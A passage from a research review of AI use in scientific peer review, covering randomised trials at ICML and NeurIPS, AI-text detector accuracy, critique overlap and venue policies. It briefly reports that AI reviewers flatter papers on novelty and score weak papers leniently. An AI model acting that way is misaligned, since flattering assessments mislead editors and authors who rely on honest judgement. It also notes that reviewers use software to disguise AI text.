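Only the difference in length, about 7%, is statistically significant. The second comparison gave similar results: reviews under the permissive policy were 199 characters longer, and scores differed by 0.002 points (95% interval −0.067 to 0.071). The trial therefore rules out all but a tiny effect of the policy on average scores. Its estimate for the acceptance rate is less precise, because with 1,686 papers under the ban it could have missed a difference of one or two percentage points.

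In the first comparison, area chairs rated reviews slightly higher under the permissive policy, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for length halved this difference, so some of it may have been a preference for longer reviews. The second comparison found no difference in quality.

These results show the effect of changing the rule, not of using a model, because some reviewers used one despite the ban and some under the permissive policy did not. Kim, Deng and colleagues ran an AI-text detector, which estimates whether a model wrote a text, on 500 reviews from each randomised group of reviewers. It classed 48.2% of the reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. The researchers argue that the policy did change behaviour, so reviewers who ignored it cannot fully explain the near-zero effects. That is right, but because the groups differed by only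 about 13 percentage points, AI use itself could have a larger effect than the comparison shows.

A standard correction gives a sense of how much it could hide. If the policy affects scores only by changing who uses a model, then for the reviewers whose behaviour it changed

*effect of using a model = effect of the policy / difference in the share using a model*

Dividing the upper end of the interval for scores, 0.071, by the difference of 0.128 gives about 0.55 points, which would be a large effect on a six-point scale. The result is much smaller if use includes help with reading, which leaves no trace in the text. In the anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban and 91.5% under the permissive policy reported using a model. Dividing by that difference of 0.69 gives only about 0.10 points. If the survey answers are typical, the trial is therefore good evidence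 that help of any kind has little effect on average scores. It is weak evidence about the reviews in which a model wrote some of the text.

Average scores could also stay the same while individual papers gained or lost. If a model made one reviewer more generous and another harsher, the conference might accept the same number of papers but different ones. The trial also did not test fully AI-written reviews, which both policies forbade. For organisers choosing between these two policies, though, the choice makes hardly any difference to average scores or, as far as the trial could detect, to the acceptance rate.

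### A chat tool on the review site at NeurIPS 2026

The design of the 2026 NeurIPS experiment comes closer to testing AI use itself. The conference built a language model into its review site and planned to randomly assign each paper on a participating reviewer's list to one of three conditions. In the first, the reviewer works without help. In the second, the reviewer can chat with the model about the paper, with minimal guidance on how to use it. In the third, the reviewer has the same model with more structured guidance.

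The same person can review one paper with AI help and another without it, which reduces the effect of differences between reviewers. The conference also records everything reviewers type into the tool and everything it produces, so researchers can see whether a reviewer asked it to explain a proof or list weaknesses. At ICML, they had to rely on a detector and people's own reports. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which ones were written with AI help, so their opinions of AI should not affect the ratings much.

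Reviewers and authors both had to consent, and people who volunteer for such an experiment may use a model more carefully than others would. A reviewer in the first condition could also secretly use a different chatbot, which would make the conditions look more alike than they are. NeurIPS had not published results by early December 2026.

### Feedback to authors before review

Google offered its Paper Assistant Tool to ICML authors from January 14 to 26, 2026, just before the submission deadline. In *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report that the tool gave feedback on about 4,500 papers, usually within about half an hour. Only a paper's own authors could see its feedback.

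In a survey with 869 responses, 73.3% of authors rated the feedback as mostly or very helpful, and 92.1% said they would use the tool again. Among authors whose papers included theory, 35.4% said it had identified significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Among those with experimental results, 31% said it had prompted them to run new experiments.

These answers are more useful than ones about general satisfaction, because an author who spends an hour repairing a proof probably believes the problem was real. But the programme had no control group, authors chose to take part, and there was at most about one response for every five papers. An author might also run an unnecessary experiment because a model suggested it and a reviewer might ask for it too. The retrospective's authors work for Google or chaired the conference, so they had an interest in the programme's success. NeurIPS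 also offered the tool to its 2026 authors, and kept it separate from both peer review and the experiment with reviewers.

A randomised trial suggests that unsolicited AI feedback has a much smaller effect. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) randomly selected half of a set of preprints posted on the server arXiv between January and June 2024. They emailed the authors a link to AI feedback, which included a review, alternative titles and a grammar check. They did not contact authors in the other half. The analysis covered 31,020 papers in 150 fields.

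Authors who received the email posted 12.55% more revised versions over the next month. Because authors seldom revise a preprint in any given month, this was an increase of only 0.005 revisions per paper, or one extra revision for every 200 papers. The average includes authors who never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the feedback must have been larger. But the email itself might have reminded some authors to update their papers, and the trial had no group that received an email without feedback.

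The effect was clearest for papers whose contacted authors all worked outside English-speaking countries. These authors posted 19.9% more revisions, while the effect for other papers was close to zero. Wang and colleagues found similar patterns for less experienced and less cited authors, and argue that AI feedback may help most where good criticism is hard to get. This is plausible, since researchers with expert colleagues nearby have less need of a model. The trial counted revisions but did not establish whether they made the papers more accurate.

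The feedback also affected authors' later writing. Among authors whose earlier papers showed little sign of AI text, the estimated share of such text in later abstracts was 15.0% for those who had received feedback and 14.2% for the others. Feedback programmes may therefore slightly increase the use of AI in writing, as well as changing the papers they cover.

### Agents4Science and NEJM AI

Agents4Science is a conference in which AI systems act as both authors and reviewers. James Zou of Stanford University, who helped organise it and also worked on the ICLR trial, describes it in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026). The conference received more than 300 AI-led submissions from 28 countries, and the organisers made the papers and AI reviews public so that other researchers could study them. A Nobel laureate in economics independently assessed one paper and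 judged it "technically very well done".

One favourable verdict provides little evidence about the other papers, and the conference was not designed to compare AI reviewers with human ones on ordinary submissions. It is mainly useful as a public collection of AI reviews. Zou thinks AI reviewers are strongest on inconsistencies that someone can check, such as a number that differs between the text and a table. He finds them weaker on novelty and significance, where some of their assessments come close to flattery.

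The journal *NEJM AI* has introduced a fast track that uses AI in reviewing. Scalene (2025), a newsletter about AI and peer review that featured the journal in its December 8 issue, argues that no author should have to wait five months for a decision. A journal can easily show that a fast track produces decisions sooner, but to learn whether they are as good, it would have to randomly assign some eligible manuscripts to ordinary review and have experts compare the outcomes.

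### Outcomes that the trials did not measure

None of these trials tested whether published papers contained fewer errors, although catching errors is a main purpose of peer review. They measured revisions, length, scores, acceptances and people's opinions. These are quick to collect, but all of them could improve even if reviewers still missed the same errors. The AAAI system found most of the planted errors in its benchmark, but nobody has shown that its live reviews led authors to correct real ones.

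The trials also did not establish whether AI helped conferences choose better papers. A stable acceptance rate does not show whether the accepted papers were better, and a paper's importance may not be clear for years. None of the trials followed reviewers long enough to see whether regular use of a model weakens their own skills, as some AAAI respondents feared. Kim, Deng and colleagues suggest that future studies measure how accurate reviews are and whether they improve authors' revisions and editors' decisions.

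Researchers could start with papers that conferences have already randomised. For example, experts who don't know which policy applied to each paper could check the papers ICML accepted from each group for serious errors. But only about 455 of those papers came from the group under the ban. An audit of that size would probably detect a difference if 6% of papers in one group and 10% in the other had a serious error, but could easily miss it if the rates were 8% and 10%.

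It would also test a policy change that is unlikely to have had much effect on errors. A full AI review of every paper is more likely to affect them, but AAAI's pilot had no control group. A conference of that size could give AI reviews to a random half of its papers (more than 11,000) and audit the accepted papers from both halves. Authors in the other half would lose little, since they would still receive human reviews.

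## Evidence from reviews that were actually submitted

Most AI use in peer review happens outside any trial, when reviewers use a chatbot without disclosing it. Researchers study this using the reviews that conferences and journals publish. Hundreds of thousands of these reviews are available, and they are the ones authors received, but they don't show which reviewers used AI, so researchers have to infer that from the text.

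### How detectors label a review

The simplest AI-text detectors count words. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, used a method of this kind that Liang, Izzo and colleagues had introduced in 2024. It starts from how common each word is in human reviews and in AI text, and assumes that a review is a mixture of the two, with α as the AI share:

*chance of a word = (1 − α) × its frequency in human text + α × its frequency in AI text*

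The estimate is the value of α that makes the review's words most likely. Sharma and colleagues counted a review as AI-assisted if this estimate was above 0.15.

Other detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, because models tend to produce likely words. Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero learn the difference from large collections of human texts and AI versions of them, and label each text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human". Pangram splits long documents into windows and classifies each one. NeurIPS, which used it on position papers in 2026, warned that a score of 100% means that every window contains AI text, not that a model wrote every word. Most reviews fit in one window, so they get a single label. Formatting can also cause errors, so Pangram removed it from ICLR papers before testing them. Models often use a markup style called Markdown, and its presence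 alone could have caused false alarms.

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI-text detectors on reviews of known origin. The study started with 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier. Models wrote new reviews of the same papers, expanded the main points of the human reviews into longer reviews, or polished the human reviews for grammar and flow. The table shows how often the two commercial detectors labelled reviews "AI" on the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied prompts.

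| Origin of the review | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| A model, given only the paper and the conference's guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| A person's main points, expanded by a model | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| A person, polished by a model | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| A person | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The best of the three free detectors, Fast-DetectGPT, caught only about 70% of the fully AI-written reviews.

### Why detectors flag polished reviews

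A model that polishes a review replaces some of the reviewer's phrasing with its own, and a detector cannot identify from the wording who thought of the criticisms. Saha and colleagues checked the polished reviews labelled "AI" by hand and found no new technical points. The detector Pangram gave that label to 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished by a version of Qwen 3.

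The label "Mixed" is even less useful for catching misconduct. GPTZero labelled only 10.5% of the polished reviews "Human", compared with 74.7% for Pangram. A conference that used GPTZero and treated "Mixed" as suspicious would therefore flag nearly 90% of them.

Those reviews came from careful prompts that told the model to preserve the content. Models often added points when reviewers attached the paper, left out that instruction or set a generous word limit. Pangram labelled around 20% of reviews polished in these ways "AI". Software meant to disguise AI text can also make it more likely to be flagged. After Saha and colleagues ran the polished reviews through one such program, GPTZero labelled 65.6% of them "AI".

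Even a low error rate produces many false accusations at a large conference:

*expected false accusations = number of innocent reviews × false-positive rate*

ICLR 2026 had about 75,800 reviews. If people had written all of them, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 76. At 3.1%, the rate for polished reviews, it would wrongly flag about 2,350. An error of 0.1 percentage points hardly affects an estimate of how common AI reviews are, but it matters a great deal to the wrongly flagged reviewers if the conference punishes them.

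### How common AI-written reviews have become

Liang, Izzo and colleagues made the first large estimate. According to Saha and colleagues, the Liang team found that models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at ICLR 2024 and three conferences held in 2023. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) counted reviews rather than measuring the share of text. GPTZero flagged 4,887 of the 28,028 reviews at ICLR 2024 as probably not purely human. After subtracting the detector's 1.7% error rate on reviews from before ChatGPT, they estimated that at least 15.8% were AI-assisted. Nearly half of the submissions had at least one flagged review. Using the word-frequency method, Sharma and colleagues classed 26.65% of reviews at ICLR 2025 as AI-assisted.

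The best-known figure is for ICLR 2026, where Pangram labelled 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. ICLR allowed reviewers to use models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, so reviewers whose reviews were labelled this way had not necessarily broken the rules.

Saha and colleagues argue that 21% is probably too high, because it may include many reviews with a substantial human contribution. Careful polishing with AI cannot explain much of the 21%, since Pangram would have labelled only about 3% of the reviews "AI" even if every reviewer had polished theirs this way. Reviews that a model expanded from a person's notes are a more likely explanation, because Pangram gives more than 90% of them the same label as reviews with no human input. A review labelled *fully AI-generated* may therefore still express a person's judgement of the paper.

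*PeerReveal* (2026) tested mixed reviews more directly. The researchers took reviews that a model had reworded and replaced varying shares of their points with AI-generated ones. Their own detector labelled 7.0% of the reviews as AI-generated when none of the points were, 30.8% when half were, and 93.5% when all were. Other detectors' results barely changed until all the points were AI-generated.

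For ICLR 2027, estimates of AI-generated text in reviews depend heavily on the detector. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) applied two open detectors, MELD and GigaCheck, to reviews from several years. Each detector's cut-off was set so that only one in a thousand reviews from before 2023 scored above it.

| Reviews | MELD | GigaCheck |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| ICLR 2025 | 17.8% | 15.9% |
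| ICLR 2026 | 44.6% | 16.5% |
| ICLR 2027 | 62.7% | 16.8% |
| Test: human reviews polished by a model | 39.5% | 7.7% |
| Test: reviews five models wrote from the paper | 100.0% | 65.6% |

The last two rows explain part of the difference. MELD flags many polished reviews, so its 62.7% must include some whose criticisms were written by the reviewers themselves. GigaCheck misses about a third of fully AI-written reviews from some models, and it may be missing more as reviewers switch to newer ones. The share of ICLR 2027 reviews that a model wrote outright could therefore be well above 16.8% or well below 62.7%. There is much stronger evidence that reviewers now use models in some way for a large share of reviews.

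The rates at journals are nearly as high. Among first-round reviews from 2024 to 2026, MELD flagged 31.4% at the PLOS journals and GigaCheck flagged 22.9%. At SciPost, a group of physics journals, MELD flagged only 11.5% and GigaCheck 3.1%.

### Reviewers who raise the same problems

A paper gets several reviewers partly because each may notice something the others miss. If they all consult similar models, they may raise the same problems. Gusev tested this by measuring critique overlap in real reviews. GPT-6 Luna listed the separate criticisms in each review, then grouped criticisms of the same paper that identified the same problem. For two reviews, the overlap coefficient is

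*critique overlap = problems both reviews raise / problems in the review that raises fewer*

If one review raises four problems, another raises eight, and they share one, their overlap is 1/4, or 25%. A paper with three reviews has three pairs to compare, and its overlap is the average of the three results. An overlap of 100% between two reviews would mean only that the longer one includes every problem in the shorter one.

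Average overlap at ICLR was between 8.9% and 10.8% for the 2020 to 2025 conferences, then rose to 12.0% in 2026 and 21.3% in 2027. The 2026 and 2027 figures are the most comparable because both come from reviews collected during the discussion phase, while earlier years have only final versions. The average pair of reviews shared 0.61 problems in 2026 and 1.10 in 2027.

A third review still raised mostly new problems in 2027, but fewer than a year earlier. In 2026, it raised about 7.2 problems on average, of which 6.12 (85%) were missing from the other two reviews. In 2027, it raised about 7.3, of which 5.46 (75%) were new.

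To see whether AI use was involved, Gusev compared reviews of the same paper, which controls for differences between papers, such as an obvious flaw that every reviewer would notice. At ICLR 2026 and 2027, two reviews that MELD flagged overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two that it did not flag. The gap was 3.0 points in 2024 and 2025, and 5.4 points across five sources of journal reviews.

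Two AI-written reviews might also be easier to match because they use similar phrases. As a check, GPT-6 Luna rewrote pairs of human reviews from before 2023 without changing their content. Polishing the reviews raised the measured overlap by 0.5 points, and rewriting them from an outline raised it by 0.9. Wording can therefore explain only a small part of the gap.

The gap could also arise because MELD tends to flag people who make common criticisms, whether or not they use a model. If so, it should also appear in reviews from before ChatGPT. Gusev treated the 45% of those reviews with the highest MELD scores as flagged, and their overlap was between 3.3 points lower and 0.2 points higher than that of the others. With GigaCheck's labels, the gap for 2026 and 2027 was 5.4 points, so it does not depend on one detector.

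The rise between 2026 and 2027 is harder to explain than the gap. Overlap between two unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. If all pairs had changed by that amount, overall overlap would have risen by 3.7 points rather than 9.3. The remaining 5.6 points are associated with flagged reviews, which became more common and overlapped more. Gusev speculates that some of the rise among unflagged reviews may come from people who put a model's criticisms in their own words, which no text detector can catch.

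In 2027 ICLR also changed its review form to ask for "critical weaknesses" instead of "weaknesses", which may have steered reviewers towards the same major points. Gusev did not isolate the new wording's effect, but reviewers listed about as many problems as before, which suggests that the effect was modest. The change does not affect the gap within papers, because all reviewers of a paper used the same form.

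No person checked how GPT-6 Luna grouped the criticisms. Three other models repeated the whole analysis on a smaller sample and found rises of 7.9 to 9.6 points, so the direction is reliable, though the exact level may not be. The finding also fits the expert study of *Nature*-family papers, in which AI reviews overlapped with each other far more than human reviews did.

### Similarity across papers

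Baumann and colleagues measured similarity another way, by converting each of the 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording) and comparing reviews of different papers. On a scale where identical embeddings score 1, pairs of reviews that Pangram had labelled fully AI-generated averaged 0.486, and pairs of other reviews averaged 0.467. The difference is small, but it appeared in all 21 subject areas.

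The difference was much larger in a simulation with 60 papers, where the average similarity between reviews of different papers was 0.646 for GPT-5.1 and 0.553 for Claude, against 0.470 for the real reviews. Both models reused stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while no phrase from the real reviewers reached 1%. Real AI-written reviews may be less uniform than simulated ones because reviewers use different models and prompts and edit the results. The comparison group also included AI-assisted reviews, which would narrow the difference.

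Embeddings are a poor substitute for counting shared problems because they mix wording with content. Gusev found that the similarity of whole reviews of the same paper barely changed between 2026 and 2027, when critique overlap rose sharply.

### Scores as predictors of acceptance

Baumann and colleagues also tested whether AI or human scores better predicted ICLR's decisions. They compared the average human score with the average AI score for 8,015 papers that had at least one human and one AI review. The AUC was 0.822 for human scores and 0.710 for AI scores. This means that in a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper would have the higher human score about 82% of the time and the higher AI score about 71% of the time.

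This comparison favours the human reviewers because an average of two or three scores is less noisy than a single score. Only a fifth of all reviews were labelled AI, so a typical paper in the sample would have had more human reviews than AI ones. Sharma and colleagues instead compared individual reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025. They counted a review as agreeing with the decision if it scored an accepted paper above 5 or a rejected one at 5 or below. Human reviews agreed 77.7% of the time and AI-assisted ones 73.8%, a much smaller difference.

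Neither study shows which reviews were right. Area chairs had read the reviews before deciding and may have given less weight to ones that looked machine-written. That would make the AI scores worse at predicting the decision even if they were just as good.

### Higher scores at ICLR 2024

*The AI Review Lottery* tested whether AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 gave higher scores than human reviews. Russo Latona and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, so differences in paper quality could not explain the result. On a ten-point scale, AI-assisted reviews scored papers 0.14 points higher on average (95% interval 0.08 to 0.19). When an AI-assisted and a human review gave different scores, the AI-assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time.

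To compare acceptance rates, the researchers then paired 2,580 papers that had exactly one AI-assisted review with papers on similar topics that had none. Both papers in a pair had the same number of reviews and the same scores from all reviewers but one. For example, a paper with human scores of 6 and 5 and an AI-assisted score of 8 could be matched with one that had human scores of 6, 5 and 7. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For borderline papers, whose shared scores averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points.

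A difference of a few points matters when a career may depend on one acceptance. The title's comparison with a lottery is fair in that authors don't choose their reviewers. Still, the effect is small next to the disagreement between human committees at NeurIPS, which rejected about half of each other's accepted papers. The matching is also less reliable than the comparison of scores, because two papers with similar abstracts and the same human scores can differ in ways that an area chair would notice.

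### AI-assisted reviews of AI-assisted papers

Authors use models too, so AI-assisted reviewers might favour AI-assisted papers. Sharma and colleagues examined this using more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. The average scores from ICLR 2024 and 2025 seem at first to support this.

| Paper | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
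| AI-assisted | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores to both groups of papers, but the difference was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. This is an interaction effect, meaning that the effect of the kind of review depends on the kind of paper.

Sharma and colleagues then restricted the comparison to 10,945 papers that had both kinds of review. The extra generosity fell from 0.38 points to about 0.10, and this remaining difference could be due to chance (p = 0.058). They found no significant interaction among accepted papers alone.

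They attribute the original effect to leniency towards weak papers. AI-assisted reviews scored the weakest papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, but scored strong papers about the same. Papers written with substantial AI help made up 6.2% of papers that a separate human reviewer had scored 3 or lower, compared with 2.2% of those scored 8 or higher.

Suppose, for example, that AI-assisted reviews add half a point to every weak paper and nothing to any strong one. If 80% of AI-assisted papers and 40% of other papers are weak, AI-assisted papers gain 0.4 points on average and the others gain 0.2. The reviews would then appear to favour AI-assisted papers, even though equally weak papers are treated alike.

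This explanation convincingly accounts for most of the effect, but it does not rule out a small preference. When the researchers divided papers by quality, each group contained only 29 to 173 AI-assisted papers, too few to detect a difference of a tenth of a point.

Human involvement seems to have reduced the leniency. When GPT-4o reviewed ICLR 2025 papers alone, it gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7, whatever their quality. Its scores exceeded those of human reviewers by 1.6 points for human-written papers and 2.2 for AI-assisted papers. Scores in real AI-assisted reviews were far closer to human scores, so reviewers who used models must have been changing the models' scores, supplying their own, or using the models only for the text.

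Area chairs seem to have kept some independence as well. Sharma and colleagues classed 49% of the meta-reviews at ICLR 2025 as AI-assisted. Among papers with similar scores, those with an AI-assisted meta-review had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. But when GPT-4o wrote meta-reviews by itself, it accepted only 19.1% of a sample of papers, whereas area chairs had accepted 46.5% of the same sample. If area chairs had simply adopted a model's recommendation, AI-assisted meta-reviews should have been associated with lower odds of acceptance.

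### Changes in what reviews criticise

*Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified the sentences of ICLR and NeurIPS reviews by topic. After ChatGPT's release, reviews became longer and more fluent. They contained more summary and more comments on surface clarity, but fewer comments on originality and replicability. The shift was stronger in AI-assisted reviews.

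Gusev found that complaints about clarity fell from 24% of ICLR criticisms in 2020–2022 to 10% in 2027. This need not contradict Wu, Zhang and colleagues, who also counted praise for clear writing and whose data end earlier. Complaints may also have fallen because authors use models to polish their papers. Over the same period, requests to widen the experiments rose from 13% to 18% of criticisms, and those about statistical rigour from 2% to 7%.

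Part of the change is that more of the criticisms concern the appendix. Conferences limit the length of the main text but usually not of the appendix, where authors put proofs, settings and additional results. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) had two GPT and two Claude models review 800 recent papers with appendices of at least 15 pages. A model then traced each weakness raised in the reviews to its source section. For the ICLR 2027 papers, an average of 62.0% of the weaknesses drew on the appendix, compared with 8.4% in human reviews from ICLR 2021 to 2024. For GPT-5, released in 2025, the share was less than 30%.

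Only 14.2% of the weaknesses raised in the AI reviews came from the appendix alone. Most of the others came from comparing the appendix with the main text. For example, one review noted that an equation multiplied a term by a variable, while two appendices gave that term's weight as 1.0. An author would want to know about that mismatch. The comparison with human reviews is also imperfect because those reviews were of older papers, some with shorter appendices.

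But the models rarely made one complaint that people often made. Of the human criticisms involving the appendix, 32.2% concerned presentation, often because the authors had moved essential explanations out of the main text, compared with 2.1% of the models' criticisms. The models also rarely criticised the opening pages, where authors explain why the problem matters. Ghosh and colleagues interpret this as a failure to distinguish the main argument from supporting detail. They did not check whether the criticisms were correct, so the study shows what the models concentrate on, not how good their advice is.

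Submitted reviews have begun to show the same pattern. In samples of 200 ICLR reviews a year, the share of weaknesses that drew on the appendix rose from 6.1% for the 2025 conference to 11.3% for 2026 and 27.6% for 2027. The second rise followed the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Ghosh and colleagues think reviewers were using these models to find weaknesses. The timing is consistent with this, but they note that it does not prove it.

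### Why the cause remains uncertain

In all of these studies, reviewers decided for themselves whether to use a model, so the results may partly reflect who chose to use one (confounding). Reviewers short of time, for instance, might raise only standard criticisms even without a model. Comparing two reviews of the same paper removes differences between papers but not between reviewers. To remove those as well, researchers would need to compare the same person's reviews with and without a model, which the chat-tool experiment at NeurIPS 2026 should allow.

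Comparisons over time are also difficult because the conferences changed. Gusev's sample of ICLR papers with at least three reviews grew from 19,461 in 2026 to 40,559 in 2027. This growth probably brought in many inexperienced reviewers, who might raise similar criticisms even without AI.

The randomised trial at ICML avoids these problems. Kim, Deng and colleagues found that allowing limited AI use had almost no effect on average scores. *The AI Review Lottery* found a difference of 0.14 points at ICLR, which is compatible with this result. A difference of 0.14 on ICLR's scale of 1 to 10 is equivalent to about 0.08 on ICML's scale of 1 to 6, and ICML's permissive policy changed the behaviour of only 13% to 69% of reviewers, depending on the measure. Even if AI use had exactly the effect seen at ICLR, the policy would have raised average scores by only 0.01 to 0.05 points, which is within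 the trial's margin of error.

The direction of the effect may also have changed. The reviewers in the ICLR score studies used models from 2023 and 2024, which mostly rated papers generously. In Guo's test, Claude Opus 5.5 rated papers more harshly than human reviewers did, so a reviewer who adopts its rating today is more likely to lower a paper's score than to raise it.

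## Rules of journals, conferences and funders, and how far they are followed

Venues differ on whether reviewers may use models. ICLR allowed its 2026 reviewers to use models if they disclosed it, while that year's Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition banned their use. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules for reviewers, collected in May 2026, at 63 conferences on AI and related fields and 48 medical journals, all highly ranked.

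| Rule for reviewers | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| AI use prohibited | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
| Some uses allowed | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
| No policy | 17 (27%) | 1 (2%) |
| Venue runs its own AI reviewing | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |

Almost all the medical journals had a rule on AI use, and they were nearly three times as likely as the conferences to ban it. Of the 18 medical journals that allowed some uses, 15 prohibited uploading the manuscript. Conferences that allowed some uses mainly allowed help with language. Less prominent venues may be more likely to have no policy.

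The last row of the table, which covers AAAI and *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*, describes what the venues themselves do rather than what they allow reviewers to do. AAAI gave thousands of papers to a model, but its policy forbids reviewers from giving papers to one.

### Confidentiality, responsibility and quality

Authors share an unpublished manuscript on the understanding that only the people handling it will read it. If a reviewer pastes it into a consumer chatbot, the chatbot's provider may store the text or train on it. AAAI also warns its reviewers that a model may reveal part of one user's input to other users. Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* argues that, because AI training is controversial, a reviewer shouldn't assume that the author would agree to it.

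This risk is much lower when the model runs on a university's own servers, or under a contract that forbids storing the text or training on it. In *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review*, Hoch (2025), head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, concedes that it may look odd for publishers to restrict reviewers' use of AI while exploring it for their own staff. Hoch defends the difference on the grounds that a publisher can control where the text goes.

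Venues also want a person to be responsible for the judgement. An editor can question reviewers, or stop using them if their advice is poor. Many rules therefore make reviewers answerable for everything they submit, whatever tools they used. In the survey that Kim, Deng and colleagues ran after ICML 2026, 82.6% of reviewers who had used a model said they stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews, while about one in six had doubts about at least some of them. The researchers did not ask this of reviewers who had worked without a model, some of whom might also have had doubts.

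The remaining concern is quality. Hoch lists a loss of rigour and specificity among the risks, along with fraud by paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers and could use AI to manipulate reviewing. NeurIPS is more open-minded, and its handbook (2026) says the field is still finding out where models improve reviewing and where they make it worse.

Quality is the least durable of these reasons. Experts already rate some AI reviews as highly as good human ones, and a rule based on quality alone would need revising whenever the models changed. Even with better models, someone would still need to answer for the decision. Better models also would not make it safe to put a manuscript into a consumer chatbot, although better contracts might.

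### Journals and publishers

Two advisory bodies influence many journals' rules. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) said in 2023 that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. In its January 2024 recommendations, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) requires reviewers to ask the journal's permission before using AI. It warns that confidentiality may rule out uploading the manuscript, and that a model's output can sound authoritative but be wrong, incomplete or biased. Most medical journals follow the ICMJE, which Fichtl and colleagues suggest is why so few of them lack a policy.

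Publishers have quickly extended their AI policies to cover reviewers. Fichtl and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mollaki in which only two of ten publishers mentioned AI use by reviewers. By 2026, the large publishers mostly allowed reviewers some AI help with language, but they differed on whether reviewers could use AI on the manuscript itself.

Elsevier updated its policy in 2026. Writing on the publisher's behalf, Panda (2026) explains in *Using AI in peer review with confidence* that reviewers may use AI to improve the language, clarity and structure of a report they have written themselves, and for a general search of the background literature. They must use a private tool, one that does not keep, reuse, share or learn from what they type, and must never give it any part of the manuscript. The assessment and recommendation must be their own. They must also name the tool and its purpose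 in the report, unless they used it only for basic checks of spelling, grammar and punctuation.

Panda's checklist includes a requirement that reviewers be certain they are not sharing any text, data, figures or findings from the manuscript with an AI tool. This is harder to follow than it looks, because a specific review is full of findings. A comment such as "the effect in the second experiment disappears without the two oldest patients" reveals an unpublished result, so a reviewer who followed the checklist literally could use AI to polish only the vaguer parts of the report. The rule is also stricter than the risk to confidentiality requires, since it keeps the manuscript out of private tools as well as public ones.

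According to Kim, Deng and colleagues, *Nature* limits AI to help with language but lets reviewers enter a paper's content into a tool that is not "unsecured or public". FirstPrinciples reports that its publisher, Springer Nature, requires reviewers to declare any AI assistance. According to Hoch, *Science* forbids reviewers to use generative AI at all, while PLOS and Wiley allow some uses, such as translating or editing their own comments. Oxford Academic is among the publishers that prohibit reviewers from uploading manuscripts to AI tools.

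A researcher who reviews for several of these journals therefore has to remember several rules. Pasting a finished report into a private chatbot to fix the grammar would break the rule at *Science*, but would be acceptable at Elsevier if the reviewer disclosed it and left out confidential details.

### Research funders

Funders' rules focus mainly on confidentiality, because applicants whose proposal leaks could lose their idea before they have had a chance to do the work. In June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) prohibited its reviewers from using generative AI, however secure the tool, to analyse applications or write critiques. In December 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) adopted a narrower rule that prohibited reviewers from uploading any part of a proposal to AI tools the agency had not approved.

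In September 2024, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public funder, published a policy that barred reviewers and panel members from using generative AI in their assessments but allowed applicants to use it with care. The European Commission's guidelines of March 2024 advise researchers to avoid substantial use of generative AI in peer review and the evaluation of proposals. These guidelines do not bind reviewers as a funder's own terms do.

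Later changes also cover applicants. In July 2025, the NIH announced that it would not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicants' original work, and limited each principal investigator to six applications a year. The limit addresses the same problem as the ICLR cap on papers per author, because AI makes it easy to write many proposals. Funders sometimes revise such notices, so a reviewer needs to check the terms of the current call.

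Some funders have also tried AI screening under their own control. The la Caixa Foundation in Spain piloted an algorithm to identify immature biomedical proposals before peer review and suggest removing them. This could save reviewers a lot of work, but it is hard to tell how many good proposals such a system would lose, because nobody finds out whether reviewers would have wanted to fund the proposals they never saw. A funder could measure this by sending a random sample of the proposals marked for removal to ordinary review, without telling the reviewers which ones. It would also need to watch for bias, since a system that learns from past awards may learn past panels' preferences for certain institutions or topics.

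### Conference rules compared

The large AI conferences have similar aims but allow quite different things.

| Conference | Reviewers may | Reviewers may not |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026, ban | Use web search and ordinary spelling and grammar checkers | Use a language model at any stage |
| ICML 2026, permissive policy | Give the paper to a private model, ask it to explain things and have it polish the review | Ask it for a summary, strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors or a draft |
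| ICLR 2027 | Use a model to assist their writing, with full disclosure | Let the final review differ substantially from their own first assessment |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Use the conference's own chat tool on specified papers | Use any other model |
| AAAI | Use tools to improve the wording of a review | Give a model any part of a paper, or have a tool generate the content |

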